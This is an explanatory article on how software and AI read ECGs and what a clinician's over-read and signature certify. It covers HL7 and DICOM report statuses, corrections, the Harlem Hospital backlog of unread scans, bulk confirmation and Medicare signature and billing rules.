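# Clinician approval of AI-read ECGs: signed reports, legal weight, audit trails and the limits of human review

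## How ECGs are recorded, read by software and reported

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity, taken through electrodes on the skin. It is cheap, quick and painless, and doctors order it for chest pain or fainting, before operations, and often as a precaution. *An Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Electrocardiograms* estimates that hospitals and clinics record around 300 million a year.

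Software reads most of these recordings first. Within seconds, the machine prints measurements and a few lines of text, such as "Normal sinus rhythm" or "Atrial fibrillation". Those lines are a preliminary report. They become the final report, the interpretation kept in the medical record, only when a clinician reviews them (the over-read), accepts or edits them (the confirmation) and signs.

### What the tracing shows

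Every heartbeat starts with an electrical wave that spreads through the heart muscle and makes it contract. The small P wave on the tracing comes from the atria, the two upper chambers. The tall, narrow QRS complex comes from the ventricles, which pump blood to the lungs and body, and the T wave comes from the ventricles as they recharge. A standard ECG uses ten electrodes to record this sequence from 12 angles, called leads. The machine measures eight leads and calculates the other four from them (lead III is lead II minus lead I), so one misplaced arm electrode can distort several leads.

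Rhythm means where the beats start and how regularly they come. In sinus rhythm, the normal state, each beat starts in the heart's natural pacemaker, the sinus node. In atrial fibrillation, the atria quiver instead of beating, the P waves disappear and the ventricles beat at irregular intervals. Clots can form in the atria and cause strokes. In a paced rhythm, an implanted pacemaker drives the beats.

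An infarct is an area of heart muscle that has died or is dying from lack of blood. It can show on the ECG in the ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave. If the ST segment rises above its usual level in certain leads, a coronary artery may have just closed. Doctors call this an ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), and even a few minutes' delay in treatment matters.

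QRS duration is the time the ventricles take to activate, and a long one suggests a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. The QT interval runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, and a long one signals a risk of dangerous rhythms. QT also shortens as the heart speeds up, so programs correct it for heart rate. GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Physician’s Guide* (2019), the manual for a widely used ECG program, lists three correction formulas, including Bazett's, which divides QT by the square root of the time between beats in seconds, and Fridericia's, which uses the cube root. At 100 beats a minute, or 0.6 seconds between beats, a QT of 400 milliseconds is corrected to 516 milliseconds by Bazett's formula and 474 by Fridericia's. With a common cut-off of 500 milliseconds, only the Bazett result is abnormal. The GE program reports Bazett's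 figure unless the printout states otherwise.

Even a perfectly read ECG can't always show whether a patient has heart disease. GE Healthcare cites a study of 391,208 patients with acute infarcts in which the first emergency department ECG was normal for 30,759, about 8 percent. Healthy people, including athletes, can have tracings that look diseased.

Recordings also differ in length and in who makes them. For a resting 12-lead ECG, a trained person places the electrodes and the patient lies still for the ten-second recording. For an ambulatory recording, the patient wears a Holter monitor (a portable recorder) or an adhesive patch for days, sometimes weeks. This catches rhythm faults that come and go, but *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz, 2026) notes that it also brings more artifact and takes a great deal of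 work to analyse. Consumer recordings come from watches, bands and patches used at home, usually with a single lead and no one to check the contact. *Automated ECG Interpretation* (Macfarlane and Kennedy, 2021) describes a study of 50 patients in which the Apple Watch 4, an old model, identified 41 percent of atrial fibrillation cases and raised no false alarms.

### From signal to printed statement

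A rule-based program applies criteria that people wrote. GE's program, 12SL, is a convenient one to follow because the company publishes its rules.

The first step is to clean the signal. Mains current adds interference at 50 or 60 Hz, and breathing makes the baseline drift. Filters remove both, but a crude drift filter can distort the ST segment enough to make a harmless tracing look like an infarct. GE Healthcare cites an emergency department study in which 93 percent of rhythm strips (continuous printouts, separate from the 12-lead report) had such distortions, which a doctor could mistake for an acute coronary problem. The 12-lead analysis avoids the distortion by filtering the recording forwards and then backwards.

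Next the program finds the beats. It adds up the filtered signal across all 12 leads and marks a QRS complex whenever the sum crosses a threshold, then raises the threshold for 200 milliseconds so that the T wave does not count as another beat. It groups beats by shape, picks the group that best represents normal conduction, and builds one typical beat from it by taking the median voltage at each instant. Using the median limits the effect of noise. If five beats measure 0, 5, 10, 15 and 100 at the same instant, the average is 26 but the median is 10. The program then marks where each wave of the typical beat starts and ends, and calculates the intervals and ST levels from those marks.

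The program then applies its diagnostic rules, starting with rhythm because later tests depend on it. For example, it does not test for an infarct when a pacemaker is driving the ventricles. Normal sinus rhythm requires a P wave of normal direction tied to the beats and an atrial rate of 60 to 100 a minute. The program tests for atrial fibrillation only if pacing and four other kinds of rhythm do not fit. The test is met if the gaps between beats vary, without any pattern, by more than 15 percent of the average gap and the program has found no regular atrial activity. An atrial rate above 400 a minute also suffices. At 75 beats a minute, the average gap is 800 milliseconds, so the longest and shortest gaps need to differ by only just over 120 milliseconds. If no rhythm fits, the program prints "Undetermined rhythm".

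A reader who knows the rules of a program like this can often trace its mistakes. For example, if noise hides the P waves of a patient in sinus rhythm with uneven beats, the recording fails the test for sinus rhythm and passes the one for atrial fibrillation.

The thresholds are partly convention. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* gives first-degree heart block, a delay between atria and ventricles, as an example of a human-written rule. A machine can diagnose it when the PR interval (start of P wave to start of QRS complex) exceeds 200 milliseconds. GE's program requires at least 210, so it would not diagnose a patient at 205 who meets the first threshold. Measurements also vary between programs. Around 2012, the developers of four leading programs met in Alabama, ran their software on the same 600 ECGs and gave the results to a statistician.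 Macfarlane and Kennedy report that all four differed, and nobody could call any of them wrong because there was no agreed true value.

A reviewer working from a standard printout sees less of the ECG than the program analysed. The printout shows 2.5 seconds of each lead, while the program analyses the full ten seconds of all 12. Many users also print through a filter that smooths the tracing, but the program analyses the rougher signal whatever the filter setting.

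### Criteria learned from recordings

A deep-learning model learns from thousands or even millions of recordings instead of being given such rules. Each recording usually has a label, such as "atrial fibrillation". The model is a network of small calculations joined by adjustable weights. It produces an answer for each recording, and the training procedure compares that answer with the label and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the next attempt closer. After many rounds, the weights act as a set of criteria that nobody wrote down. Convolutional networks, a common design, pass small pattern detectors along the waveform to pick up local shapes. Transformers, which Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz describe as the dominant design now, relate distant parts of the recording to one another, and developers often pretrain them on unlabelled ECGs before training them to recognise a particular diagnosis.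 Some techniques can highlight the stretch of waveform that contributed most to an answer, but they don't show what criteria the model applied to it.

Some commercial products combine the two kinds of software. GE's largely rule-based program, for example, has had an optional neural-network tool for acute coronary syndromes since 2011.

The labels used to train ECG software very often come from old over-reads, because a hospital archive in which cardiologists have confirmed every ECG is a ready-made training set. The readings that cardiologists sign can therefore influence later software. Macfarlane and Kennedy argue that a model trained this way cannot inherently improve on cardiologists at the complete interpretation of a 12-lead ECG. They acknowledge that others disagree, and they concede that software has the advantage of reading the same tracing the same way each time, whereas a cardiologist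 who sees it again weeks later will sometimes read it differently.

How accurate an ECG program appears depends on the standard used to judge it. A European project collected ECGs from 1,220 patients whose condition doctors had established by other means, and in 1991 it published a comparison of diagnostic programs against both the clinical diagnoses and the joint opinion of eight cardiologists. Programs built on classical criteria came closer to the cardiologists, while those built on probabilities came closer to the clinical diagnoses. Macfarlane and Kennedy give the example of a patient whose main pumping chamber has thickened but whose tracing looks normal. The cardiologist and the classical program both classify the ECG as normal, so they agree but miss the patient's condition. Agreement between the software and the clinician who signs the report is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy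 than it looks, especially if the software was trained on clinicians' readings. Developers can avoid this problem by taking training labels from other tests, such as heart ultrasound, and some models trained this way report disease that no reader can reliably see in the tracing.

Attempts to automate ECG reading began in Washington in 1957, when the cardiologist Hubert Pipberger started work at the Veterans Administration hospital. Two years later Cesar Caceres, also in Washington, based a program on the 12 leads and the criteria that doctors already used. Groups in Japan built their own systems in the 1960s, according to the Japanese *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*. By about 1971 Glasgow Royal Infirmary was routinely reading ECGs with a minicomputer, while one technician ran the tape recorder and another watched the signal on an oscilloscope. Marquette,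 later bought by GE, launched its 12SL program in 1980 and in 1982 put it into a machine that produced a reading at the bedside in under ten seconds. Macfarlane tried neural networks in the early 1990s and found no great advantage over ordinary criteria. Neural networks have since become far deeper, and the datasets have grown too. *Artificial intelligence-based ECG analysis* attributes today's American research collections of millions of ECGs to the early spread of digital archives in US hospitals.

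### Who reads the ECG, and when

The clinician who orders an ECG is usually the one who acts on it. This may be an emergency doctor, a general practitioner or a surgeon, or a paramedic in an ambulance. A technician or nurse makes the recording, and every later step depends on how carefully they do it. Swapped chest electrodes are a common cause of false infarct readings, and in one study of 60 heart patients the waveform changed visibly when a chest electrode was more than two centimetres out of place.

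The over-reader is usually a cardiologist, but local practice varies. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues, 2025), a British emergency doctor said that whichever physician is in charge signs off the department's ECGs. In the early 1970s, the Mayo Clinic trained experienced technicians to review the computer's reports, and they eventually over-read them independently.

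Clinicians differ in how they treat the printed reading. Most of the 23 whom Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues interviewed distrusted it, and several had learned early on to ignore it. But ignoring it can be hard, and one junior doctor recalled being "terrified" by a printout headed "STEMI" when they could find no STEMI on the tracing. Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom (2026), in *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, interviewed 12 physicians in Stockholm and found more trust, at least in normal readings, though one did not use the software at all. Both samples were small and recruited by invitation and word of mouth, so they are a guide to the range of habits but give little indication of how common each one is.

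Doctors rarely wait for a signed ECG report before treating a patient. The American Heart Association recommends that a physician interpret the ECG of every adult with chest pain within 10 minutes, because a STEMI may need a blocked artery opened at once (Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues, 2023, *Validity of Computer-interpreted “Normal” and “Otherwise Normal” ECG*). Ambulance crews can record the ECG on the way and send it ahead. The software's reading is available at that point, but the cardiologist's usually is not, because specialists cannot stand by for every tracing and work through them later. At the hospital in *Automatic triage of twelve-lead electrocardiograms using deep convolutional neural networks*, a cardiologist or cardiology resident over-reads all ECGs from other departments within 24 hours, or sooner if another physician asks for a consultation. By then the doctor at the bedside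 has looked at the tracing, quite possibly with the software's reading printed above it, and made a decision.

GE registered its program with the American regulator as a source of initial interpretations, which the physician may confirm, edit or delete. The manual warns that a qualified physician must review every analysis. The physician's signature might add a check on the software, which is useful only if the signer notices errors and corrects them in time to help the patient. Even a careful correction can reach the record a day after the patient went home. Or the signature might add a named person who answers for the report, even if that person barely glanced at the tracing and would not have caught an error.

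## The stages of an ECG report: preliminary, final, corrected

An ECG report can go through several versions, and a doctor may treat the patient based on one that somebody later changes. Hospital systems therefore give each version a status. Two international standards, FHIR and DICOM, name these statuses. FHIR, published by the organisation HL7, covers the exchange of health records. DICOM covers medical images, recordings such as ECGs, and the reports on them. Some ECG systems use different labels, but all of them have to handle the same steps.

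| Step | Who takes it | HL7 status | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | ECG software | "partial" | An unconfirmed reading that doctors can already see |
| Edit | The over-reader, before signing | "modified", if the earlier reading had already gone out | A revised draft |
| Confirmation | A clinician whom the hospital authorises to sign | "final" | A signed and locked report |
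| Addendum | An authorised clinician | "appended" | The signed text, unchanged, with new text added |
| Correction | An authorised clinician | "corrected" | A new current version, with the old one in the history |
| Retraction | An authorised clinician, or records staff | "entered-in-error" | A notice of withdrawal, with the old version in the history |

### From the first reading to the signature

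HL7's *CodeSystem diagnostic-report-status* uses "preliminary" when verified early results are available and "partial" when data may be incomplete or unverified. An unsigned reading that no person has checked is therefore, strictly, "partial". A hospital that sends it out as "preliminary" implies that somebody has already looked at it.

The over-reader may change the reading before signing. If others have already received the earlier text, the status becomes "modified". HL7 added that status in release 5 of FHIR, so a system built on an older release has no separate status for a draft that changed after it went out.

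A report is "final" when it is complete and an authorised person has verified it. The report format in HL7's *Resource DiagnosticReport* has a field for whoever is responsible for the conclusions, but the field is optional and can hold an organisation instead of an individual. Unless national or local rules are stricter, a report can therefore be final in HL7's terms without naming any individual.

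DICOM is stricter here. Under DICOM (2026), a structured report has one flag for whether its content is complete and another for whether someone has verified it. Only a complete report can be "verified", and it must then carry the name of a "verifying observer", that person's organisation, and the date and time. The verifying observer accepts responsibility for the content. (What that acceptance amounts to in law depends on each country's signature rules.)

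DICOM separates a report's author, who creates the content, from an attestor, who signs without legal authority to verify it, and from the verifying observer. In one of the standard's examples, a device is the author, a technologist attests the document and a physician verifies it. If an ECG report recorded these roles, a later reader could see that a technician had checked the software's reading before the cardiologist signed. The same person can't be both attestor and verifying observer on one report.

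### What the lock allows

Confirmation locks the report, so people can change it only by creating a new version with its own author and time. The new version replaces the old one as the current report, so the next doctor doesn't have to guess which to trust. The old version stays retrievable because without it nobody could later establish what the treating doctor had read.

In DICOM, the current version is the report with the latest verification time among those marked both "verified" and "final". However, the preliminary-or-final flag is optional, so a receiver can't reliably apply this rule when a system leaves it out. A new report that reuses text from an earlier one must also link back to it, but the link is optional if a cardiologist rewrites the report from scratch.

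HL7's "corrected" status code shows that a report has changed but doesn't contain the earlier wording. That wording is lost unless the hospital's own system keeps it.

Once a report is locked, an addendum suits new information, such as a comparison with an old tracing that has just arrived from another hospital. A mistake needs a correction, which removes the false statement from the current version. An addendum would leave the false statement in place, and a hurried reader may stop before reaching the addition. HL7's broader status, "amended", covers any change after the final report. A cardiologist might use it to reword a conclusion that was not wrong.

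A retraction withdraws the whole report, for instance because a technician filed the recording under the wrong patient. HL7 says to change the status to "entered-in-error", replace the conclusion with a notice of withdrawal, and retract the measurements as well. The measurements are easy to forget because a system may store them separately from the text, and if they remain, the wrong patient's chart still contains another person's QT interval.

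The instructions are unclear when a doctor has already acted on the withdrawn report. The definition of "entered-in-error" includes a note to use "cancelled" instead if real-world activity has occurred. But HL7 defines "cancelled" as a report that is unavailable because the measurement never started or never finished. An ECG that someone recorded, misfiled and used for treatment fits neither definition. The older release 4 of HL7 has the same wording, so hospitals have had to decide for themselves which code to use. Whichever they choose, they need a separate note that somebody relied on the report.

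### One recording, three versions

An invented case shows how the versions can differ. A woman of 70 arrives at an emergency department early on a Monday with chest pain and vomiting. A nurse records an ECG, and at 02:14 the software prints "inferior infarct", meaning damage to the lower wall of the heart. At 02:20 the emergency doctor reads the tracing with that line above it, gives her aspirin, orders blood tests, prescribes ondansetron for the vomiting and admits her to a ward. Ondansetron can lengthen the QT interval, but nothing on the printout suggests that hers is already long.

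The cardiologist reviews the recording later that morning. The software had diagnosed an infarct from small Q waves (downward deflections at the start of the QRS complex) in the lower leads, which the cardiologist judges to be normal. It had also marked the end of the T wave too early, which made the QT interval look shorter than it was. The cardiologist deletes the infarct diagnosis, adds "prolonged QT interval" and signs at 09:40. The report is now final and locked, seven hours and 20 minutes after the emergency doctor acted on the preliminary version. This would meet a hospital target of over-reading every ECG within 24 hours.

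Deleting the infarct finding may spare the patient some tests, but adding the long QT is urgent because she may still be receiving a drug that makes it longer. The emergency doctor has gone home, so the ward team needs to know. They looked at the ECG when she arrived and have no particular reason to open it again. The cardiologist therefore has to ring the ward, or be certain that the system sends an alert that somebody there will read.

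LSU Law Center's *Cardiology*, part of a handbook on medical law, similarly warns cardiologists that over-reading routine ECGs creates a duty to ensure that someone acts properly on the result. It says they should know whether the patient's drugs suit the ECG findings, and intervene if not. The handbook is undated and covers only the United States, but the invented patient probably could not be safe under any weaker duty.

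She goes home on Tuesday, and the discharge letter to her general practitioner quotes the 09:40 report. On Wednesday the result of a heart ultrasound arrives, showing an old scar in the lower wall. The cardiologist looks at the tracing again, accepts that the Q waves were significant after all, and changes the report to "old inferior infarct, prolonged QT interval". This is a correction, because the signed report was wrong. If the cardiologist had only added the ultrasound result below the existing text, it would have been an addendum.

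| Person | Version they used | What they need to hear |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency doctor | Monday 02:14, "inferior infarct" | Both later changes, as feedback; the treatment is over |
| Ward team | Monday 02:14, then 09:40 if somebody tells them | The long QT, on Monday morning |
| General practitioner | Monday 09:40, quoted in the letter | The old infarct, on Wednesday |
| Patient | Whatever the ward team told her | That she has had an infarct and may need long-term treatment |

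The software's first line was more accurate about the infarct than the first signed report. Nobody could have known this from the status code on Monday, because "final" means that an authorised person has verified the report, and that person can be wrong.

### Confirming suggestions and checking drafts

Newer systems change what the clinician confirms. AI-HEART, from a company in Cyprus, analyses ambulatory recordings with three leads instead of 12. *A Novel end-to-end Digital Health System Using Deep Learning-based ECG Analysis* (Kontou, Miroshnikova and colleagues, 2026) describes how deep-learning models read the recording in the background before the case appears in a worklist with a summary of the main findings. The clinician opens the case to see the raw tracing, the intervals, and the suggested rhythms with confidence scores, and can confirm, modify or reject the suggestions before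 finalising the report. The system stores the clinician's edits, which the developers can use to refine later models.

This keeps a clear line between suggestion and report, but a clinician can reject only what the software has suggested. AI-HEART classifies rhythms in ten-second windows, and a three-day recording contains 25,920 of them, more than anyone will read. In the company's internal test, the model found 76.5 percent of the windows with second-degree type I heart block, in which some beats fail to pass from the atria to the ventricles. It made no correct suggestion for the rest, so a clinician would have to notice them in the raw tracing.

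AI-HEART can also re-analyse old recordings in batches when the company updates its models. A proper lock would stop the new output from altering a signed report. The new output would have to be kept alongside the report as an unconfirmed reading until a clinician decided whether the report needed correcting.

No one yet knows how well any of this works in a clinic. Kontou and colleagues tested the models only on internal data, and several of the researchers work for the developer. They say certification is still to come, and they have not yet studied whether clinicians find the interface usable or whether patients benefit.

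ATRIA, a system from the South Korean company MedicalAI, gives the clinician a drafted report to start from, whereas AI-HEART gives a list of rhythms and measurements. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026, *ATRIA*) built ATRIA from several "agents", programs based on a language model that each have one job. One agent runs the company's ECG models and collects the measurements. Another writes the report and links each section to the data behind it. A third compares the draft with the data and flags statements that lack support, and a fourth can search an ECG library for evidence. The clinician can then question or revise a single finding, or attach a blood result and have only the affected sections rewritten.

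One of the four demonstrations by Hong and colleagues shows both the appeal and a limit of this approach. The draft described a corrected QT interval of 444 milliseconds as borderline, but gave the borderline range as starting at 450 for men and 460 for women. The checking agent correctly flagged the sentence because those cut-offs were not in the patient's data, but the printed verdict omits the more obvious error, that 444 is below both cut-offs. Hong and colleagues are all employees of the company, and the four demonstrations do not measure how accurate the reports are.

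An experiment on a different system better shows how useful linked evidence is. In *RAG-TRACE*, Irankhah, Salehzehi and Hosseini (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old language model, write reports on 1,083 patients. For each report, a keyword search supplied three criteria from a library of 47. In 46.8 percent of the reports, the model applied at least one criterion that the patient's measurements either contradicted or could not test. Contradictions were rare. A program withdrew 647 unsupported criteria, of which 639 had no numerical test. The problem came largely from the library, which included entries on paper speed and blood potassium, among others. When Irankhah and colleagues cut it to 14 testable criteria, the share of affected reports fell to 13.8 percent.

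More worryingly, withdrawing the bad criteria changed none of the diagnoses, because the program removed only the stated reasons. Of the 204 criteria that the measurements supported, only 27.5 percent corresponded to a statement in the cardiologist's own reading of the ECG. A clinician who checks that a cited number is correct has therefore not yet checked the diagnosis, and a report with a reference beside every sentence may tempt them to stop there.

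### Reports that never become final

All of this assumes that somebody opens the report. The best-documented case in which nobody did involves echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart) at Harlem Hospital in New York. In May 2010 the hospital's operator, NYC Health and Hospitals Corporation (2010), disclosed that cardiologists had left nearly 4,000 scans from the previous three years unreviewed. The hospital performed about 2,500 a year, so more than half had gone unread.

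The cause is directly relevant to ECG software. Trained technicians looked at every scan first, and the cardiologists gave priority to those the technicians had marked as abnormal while the others waited. According to DNAinfo (2010), a local news site relaying the *New York Times*, technicians moved inconclusive and negative results into a rarely used computer directory. For thousands of patients, a first reading meant for sorting the work became the only reading. The corporation called this reliance on technicians inappropriate.

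Becker's Hospital Review's *Number of Unread Echocardiograms at Harlem Hospital Greater Than Suspected* reported that the count of unread echocardiograms had risen to 5,000, going back to 2005. The Legal Examiner, a legal blog, reported another 2,000 that doctors had read and annotated but never signed. Those would also count as unconfirmed reports, but they are much less dangerous because a doctor had at least seen the scan.

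How much harm followed is in dispute. Officials said after the first 1,500 reviews that no patient needed follow-up. But in July the medical blog KevinMD (2010), citing the *New York Times*, quoted a cardiologist from another hospital who had read some of the scans. He said that about half were abnormal and that 20 to 30 percent of the patients needed immediate care. At least 200 of the patients had died, although nobody had shown that an unread scan was the cause. A month later KevinMD relayed the hospital's final figures: 7,000 tests, 14 patients whom doctors might have misdiagnosed, and no adverse effects among the 12 whom the hospital had contacted. (The 7,000 probably includes the scans that doctors had read but not signed.)

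These accounts can't both describe the whole backlog, because 20 percent of 5,000 would be 1,000 patients, not 14. The cardiologist had seen only part of the backlog, and that part may have been unusually bad. The hospital was assessing its own failure. Even by the hospital's figures, the technicians had sorted some abnormal scans into the pile that nobody read.

Software that sorts ECGs could lead to the same pattern. If cardiologists start with the tracings the software marks as abnormal and never finish the list, the unread tracings will include those with diagnoses the software missed, where an over-read would have been most useful. Harlem's remedy was simple enough to copy. The corporation set a two-working-day limit for reading every scan, had the medical director count the unread ones each month, and reported the figures to a board committee each quarter.

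VA OIG (2020), the inspectorate of the American veterans' department, investigated allegations of late ECG readings at the department's Indianapolis hospital and did not substantiate the delays. It measured the time from the test to the end of the initial interpretation, so its findings don't show how long a later correction takes to reach the doctor who needs it.

A single unread report can matter as much as a backlog. American College of Cardiology's *Business of Medicine* (2026) describes a patient whose wearable monitor recorded serious cardiac events that nobody reviewed for six weeks. Meanwhile, staff had left a voicemail describing the findings as benign, and nobody had acknowledged an ultrasound result showing weakened pumping. The patient had a STEMI and died a few days later. With so many failures, it is impossible to say whether a prompt reading would have saved the patient, but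 the college's commentary is clear that staff should have passed the findings to the cardiologist as soon as the monitor detected them.

Bulk confirmation can make every report final even though perhaps nobody has read any of them. If a system lets a cardiologist select 60 tracings that the software has classified as normal and sign them with one click, each becomes "final" and "verified", just as it would after two minutes of study, and the backlog of unsigned reports drops to zero. The logs would show 60 verification times within the same minute, but someone would have to examine them to notice. There is little public evidence of how often this happens, which is not very reassuring, because a count of unsigned reports would never detect it.

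### Old versions in other systems

Correcting a report in the hospital's ECG archive does not automatically change copies elsewhere. The paper printout in the example patient's chart will still have "inferior infarct" at the top. HL7 lets hospitals attach the whole report as a PDF, and a PDF that a clinic saved on Monday will not change when the hospital corrects the report on Wednesday. HL7 therefore instructs makers of receiving systems to pay careful attention to revised reports and to handle withdrawn ones properly.

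The updated report may also never arrive. Pulse's *GPs left to deal with more than 700,000 unsent hospital letters* found that English hospital trusts had failed to deliver at least 724,000 letters to general practitioners, and that IT failures at 18 or more trusts had held back thousands. These were ordinary letters rather than ECG corrections, but a correction is easier to lose because the practice already has a letter about the visit and has no reason to expect another.

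Even when the connection works, the receiving program gets only the reports it requests. Oracle, which sells hospital record systems, advises programmers to filter reports by status if they want only final or corrected results, or want to leave out those entered in error. A programmer could easily request only "final" reports, reasonably assuming that "final" means finished. The program would then receive the invented patient's report on Monday but miss the new version on Wednesday, because its status had changed to "corrected".

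## What a clinician's signature certifies

A cardiologist's signature on an ECG report can mean four things: that the cardiologist wrote the report (authorship), looked at it before approving it (review), personally read the tracing and is reporting what it shows (interpretation), or answers for the report, whoever wrote it (responsibility). When a doctor writes a report from scratch, all four are usually true. With ECGs, some can easily be false, because software wrote most of the text and a cardiologist can take responsibility for it without studying the tracing. The DICOM standard has no role reserved for someone who has read the tracing independently.

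American rules on the signature come from several sources. Medicare, the federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, has one rule for hospital records and another for paying doctors. Three professional societies published a joint statement on computer-read ECGs in 2007. Other laws determine when a click counts as a signature.

| Rule | Authorship | Review | Interpretation | Responsibility |
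|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare, hospital records | Required unless the signer takes responsibility | Required | Not mentioned | Required unless the signer is the author |
| Medicare, payment | Disputed if software wrote the text | Required | Required | Not mentioned |
| 2007 professional statement | Not required | Required | Unclear | Implied |
| Electronic-signature law | Not required | Not required | Not required | Only an intention to sign |

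### The hospital record

Hospitals that take part in Medicare must meet a federal condition on medical records, 42 CFR 482.24. As printed in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2021), it requires every entry to be legible, complete, dated, timed and authenticated by the person responsible for "providing or evaluating" the service. The word "evaluating" allows a cardiologist to authenticate an ECG reading that software wrote.

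In its *Revised Appendix A, Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals* (2009), the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, tells hospital inspectors how to apply the rule. The signer must take a specific action to verify that the entry is accurate and that they either wrote it or are responsible for it. Initials or a computer code are acceptable if the hospital can tell whose they are and nobody lends their code to a colleague. The hospital must also show how it prevents changes to an entry after authentication, so locking the signed report is a legal requirement.

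CMS does not accept automatic authentication, in which a doctor approves an entry that they cannot review, for example because nobody has transcribed it yet or the system can't display it. The hospital needs a way to establish that the doctor approved the entry after it was created. CMS also doesn't count silence as approval. If a hospital set its ECG system to finalise any reading that no cardiologist had objected to within 24 hours, the reports would be marked "final" and might carry a cardiologist's name, but by CMS's standard nobody would have authenticated them.

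Bulk confirmation is harder to judge. A cardiologist who signs 60 normal tracings with one click has taken an action, the readings already existed, and the cardiologist could have opened any of them. The guidelines rule out approving an entry that the doctor cannot review, but they don't expressly cover one that the doctor could have reviewed and didn't. An inspector could still object that one click can't verify the accuracy of 60 entries. That seems the better reading of the guidelines, but an inspector who sampled the records would find each one properly signed.

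The guidelines give ECG printouts as an example of a document whose printed time isn't enough, because it shows when the machine made the recording, not when a doctor looked at it. The doctor must sign, date and time the printout, or confirm having reviewed it in another signed document, such as a progress note. In the invented case of the woman with chest pain, the cardiologist's signature at 09:40 would authenticate the report. It would not show that the emergency doctor had read the tracing at 02:20, so that doctor needs to have made a note too.

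These guidelines are old but apparently still in force. CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) lists the passages the agency revised this March, including several on medical records but not the one on authentication.

### What Medicare pays for

A one-line note that a doctor reviewed the ECG may be enough for the hospital record, but it does not earn a fee. Medicare pays separately for an "interpretation and report" and not for a "review". When an emergency doctor glances at an ECG while examining a patient, the payment for the visit already covers that review. CMS drew the distinction in a 1995 rule, which the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) reproduces in ACEP's *CMS Final Rule on X-Ray/EKG Interpretations*. (EKG is another abbreviation for ECG.)

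Palmetto GBA, a private contractor that processes Medicare claims, explains in *X-rays or EKGs Furnished to Emergency Room Patients* (2020) that a note reading "EKG-normal" counts only as a review. Medicare expects a complete written report like one from a specialist, covering the findings, relevant clinical issues and any earlier results available for comparison. "EKG-normal" gives a conclusion without findings, so a later reader could not tell what the rhythm was, whether the doctor had checked the QT interval, or whether the tracing had changed since the patient's last visit.

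ACEP's *X-Ray - EKG FAQ* (2024) lists rate, rhythm, axis (the overall direction of the heart's electrical activity), intervals, ST changes and comparison with earlier ECGs among the items a report may include. An adequate note might therefore read: "Sinus rhythm at 75, normal axis and intervals, no ST changes, same as last year; nothing to suggest an infarct as the cause of the pain." Medicare lets the doctor put this in the ordinary emergency notes, though ACEP warns that some contractors have stricter rules. At least one private insurer also refuses to pay for a note as short as "ECG – normal" (Priority Health, *ECG interpretation*).

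Medicare's payment rule comes closest to requiring the doctor to have read the tracing personally. In 1995 a radiologist complained to CMS that nurses and medical students were making the first readings of emergency X-rays. The agency replied that a physician could not provide a written interpretation of an X-ray without personally viewing it, and the same rule covers ECGs. But the payer sees only the paperwork, so a report with a full set of pasted-in measurements appears to qualify even if the doctor barely looked at the tracing. A note that says only "EKG-normal" earns no separate fee, even if the doctor studied the tracing for two minutes.

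Doctors receive a small fee for reading a 12-lead ECG that someone else recorded, which they bill under code 93010 in the American Medical Association's list of billing codes (CPT). The *Reimbursement Guide* from AliveCor, which sells portable ECG devices, gives the national average Medicare payment for 2026 as $8.35. Medicare calculates payments by multiplying the number of units assigned to a service by a dollar amount per unit. AliveCor lists 0.25 units for this code, and the American College of Cardiology's *CMS Releases 2026 Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2025) gives the amount per unit as $33.4009, which makes $8.35. A table in Part B News, a publication on Medicare billing, has the same figure, up from $7.76. Doctors in certain alternative payment schemes receive about $8.39 because their amount per unit is slightly higher.

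Of the 0.25 units, 0.17 are for the physician's own work, or about $5.68. That gives the physician little financial reason to spend long on a tracing the software has labeled normal. If the payer accepts the reports, sixty readings at the full rate pay $501, whether the physician spends two hours on them or approves them all with one click.

### Signing with "agree"

Whether the payer should accept a signed ECG report depends partly on an old dispute. If the software has printed the rate, the intervals and a diagnosis, and the doctor only writes "agree" underneath and signs, has the doctor produced an interpretation?

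Medicare's contractors have differed on what a signature certifies. *Know What Counts for ECG Interpretation*, in the billing newsletter Cardiology Coding Alert, describes the position of WPS, the contractor for Michigan, which asked the physician to note agreement or disagreement with the computer's report, correct anything wrong or missing, and sign. In WPS's example, the printout diagnosed right bundle branch block, a conduction fault, in a patient whose pacemaker was driving every beat. WPS expected the physician to reject that diagnosis, state the paced rhythm and its rate, and agree with the rest.

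CIGNA Medicare, another contractor at the time, took the opposite view. According to Cardiology Coding Alert's *Bill Pre-Op EKG Documentation Right*, it treated "agree", or a bare signature on the computer's report, as a review that the visit fee already covered. It required the doctor to supply detailed results and show "careful interpretive work". Both contractors' advice is old (the WPS page appears to date from 2010), so a doctor billing today would need to ask the current contractor.

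ED Coding and Reimbursement Alert's *John Hancock Might Not Cut It for EKGs* advises that whether an emergency doctor can bill for an ECG by signing the computer's reading depends on the payer. A payer that follows CPT strictly will probably refuse the claim, because CPT requires a separately identifiable written report. But CMS compares the report with what a specialist would produce. The newsletter reasons that if the hospital's cardiologists routinely sign the computer's text with "agree", emergency doctors should be able to do the same. That argument makes the standard depend on how much the local cardiologists write.

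There is a good case for accepting "agree", because retyping a correct heart rate helps nobody and may introduce mistakes. But the word looks the same whether the doctor studied the tracing or didn't open it. The correction in the WPS example is much better evidence that the doctor read the ECG, because a doctor could hardly have made it without looking at the tracing or knowing about the pacemaker.

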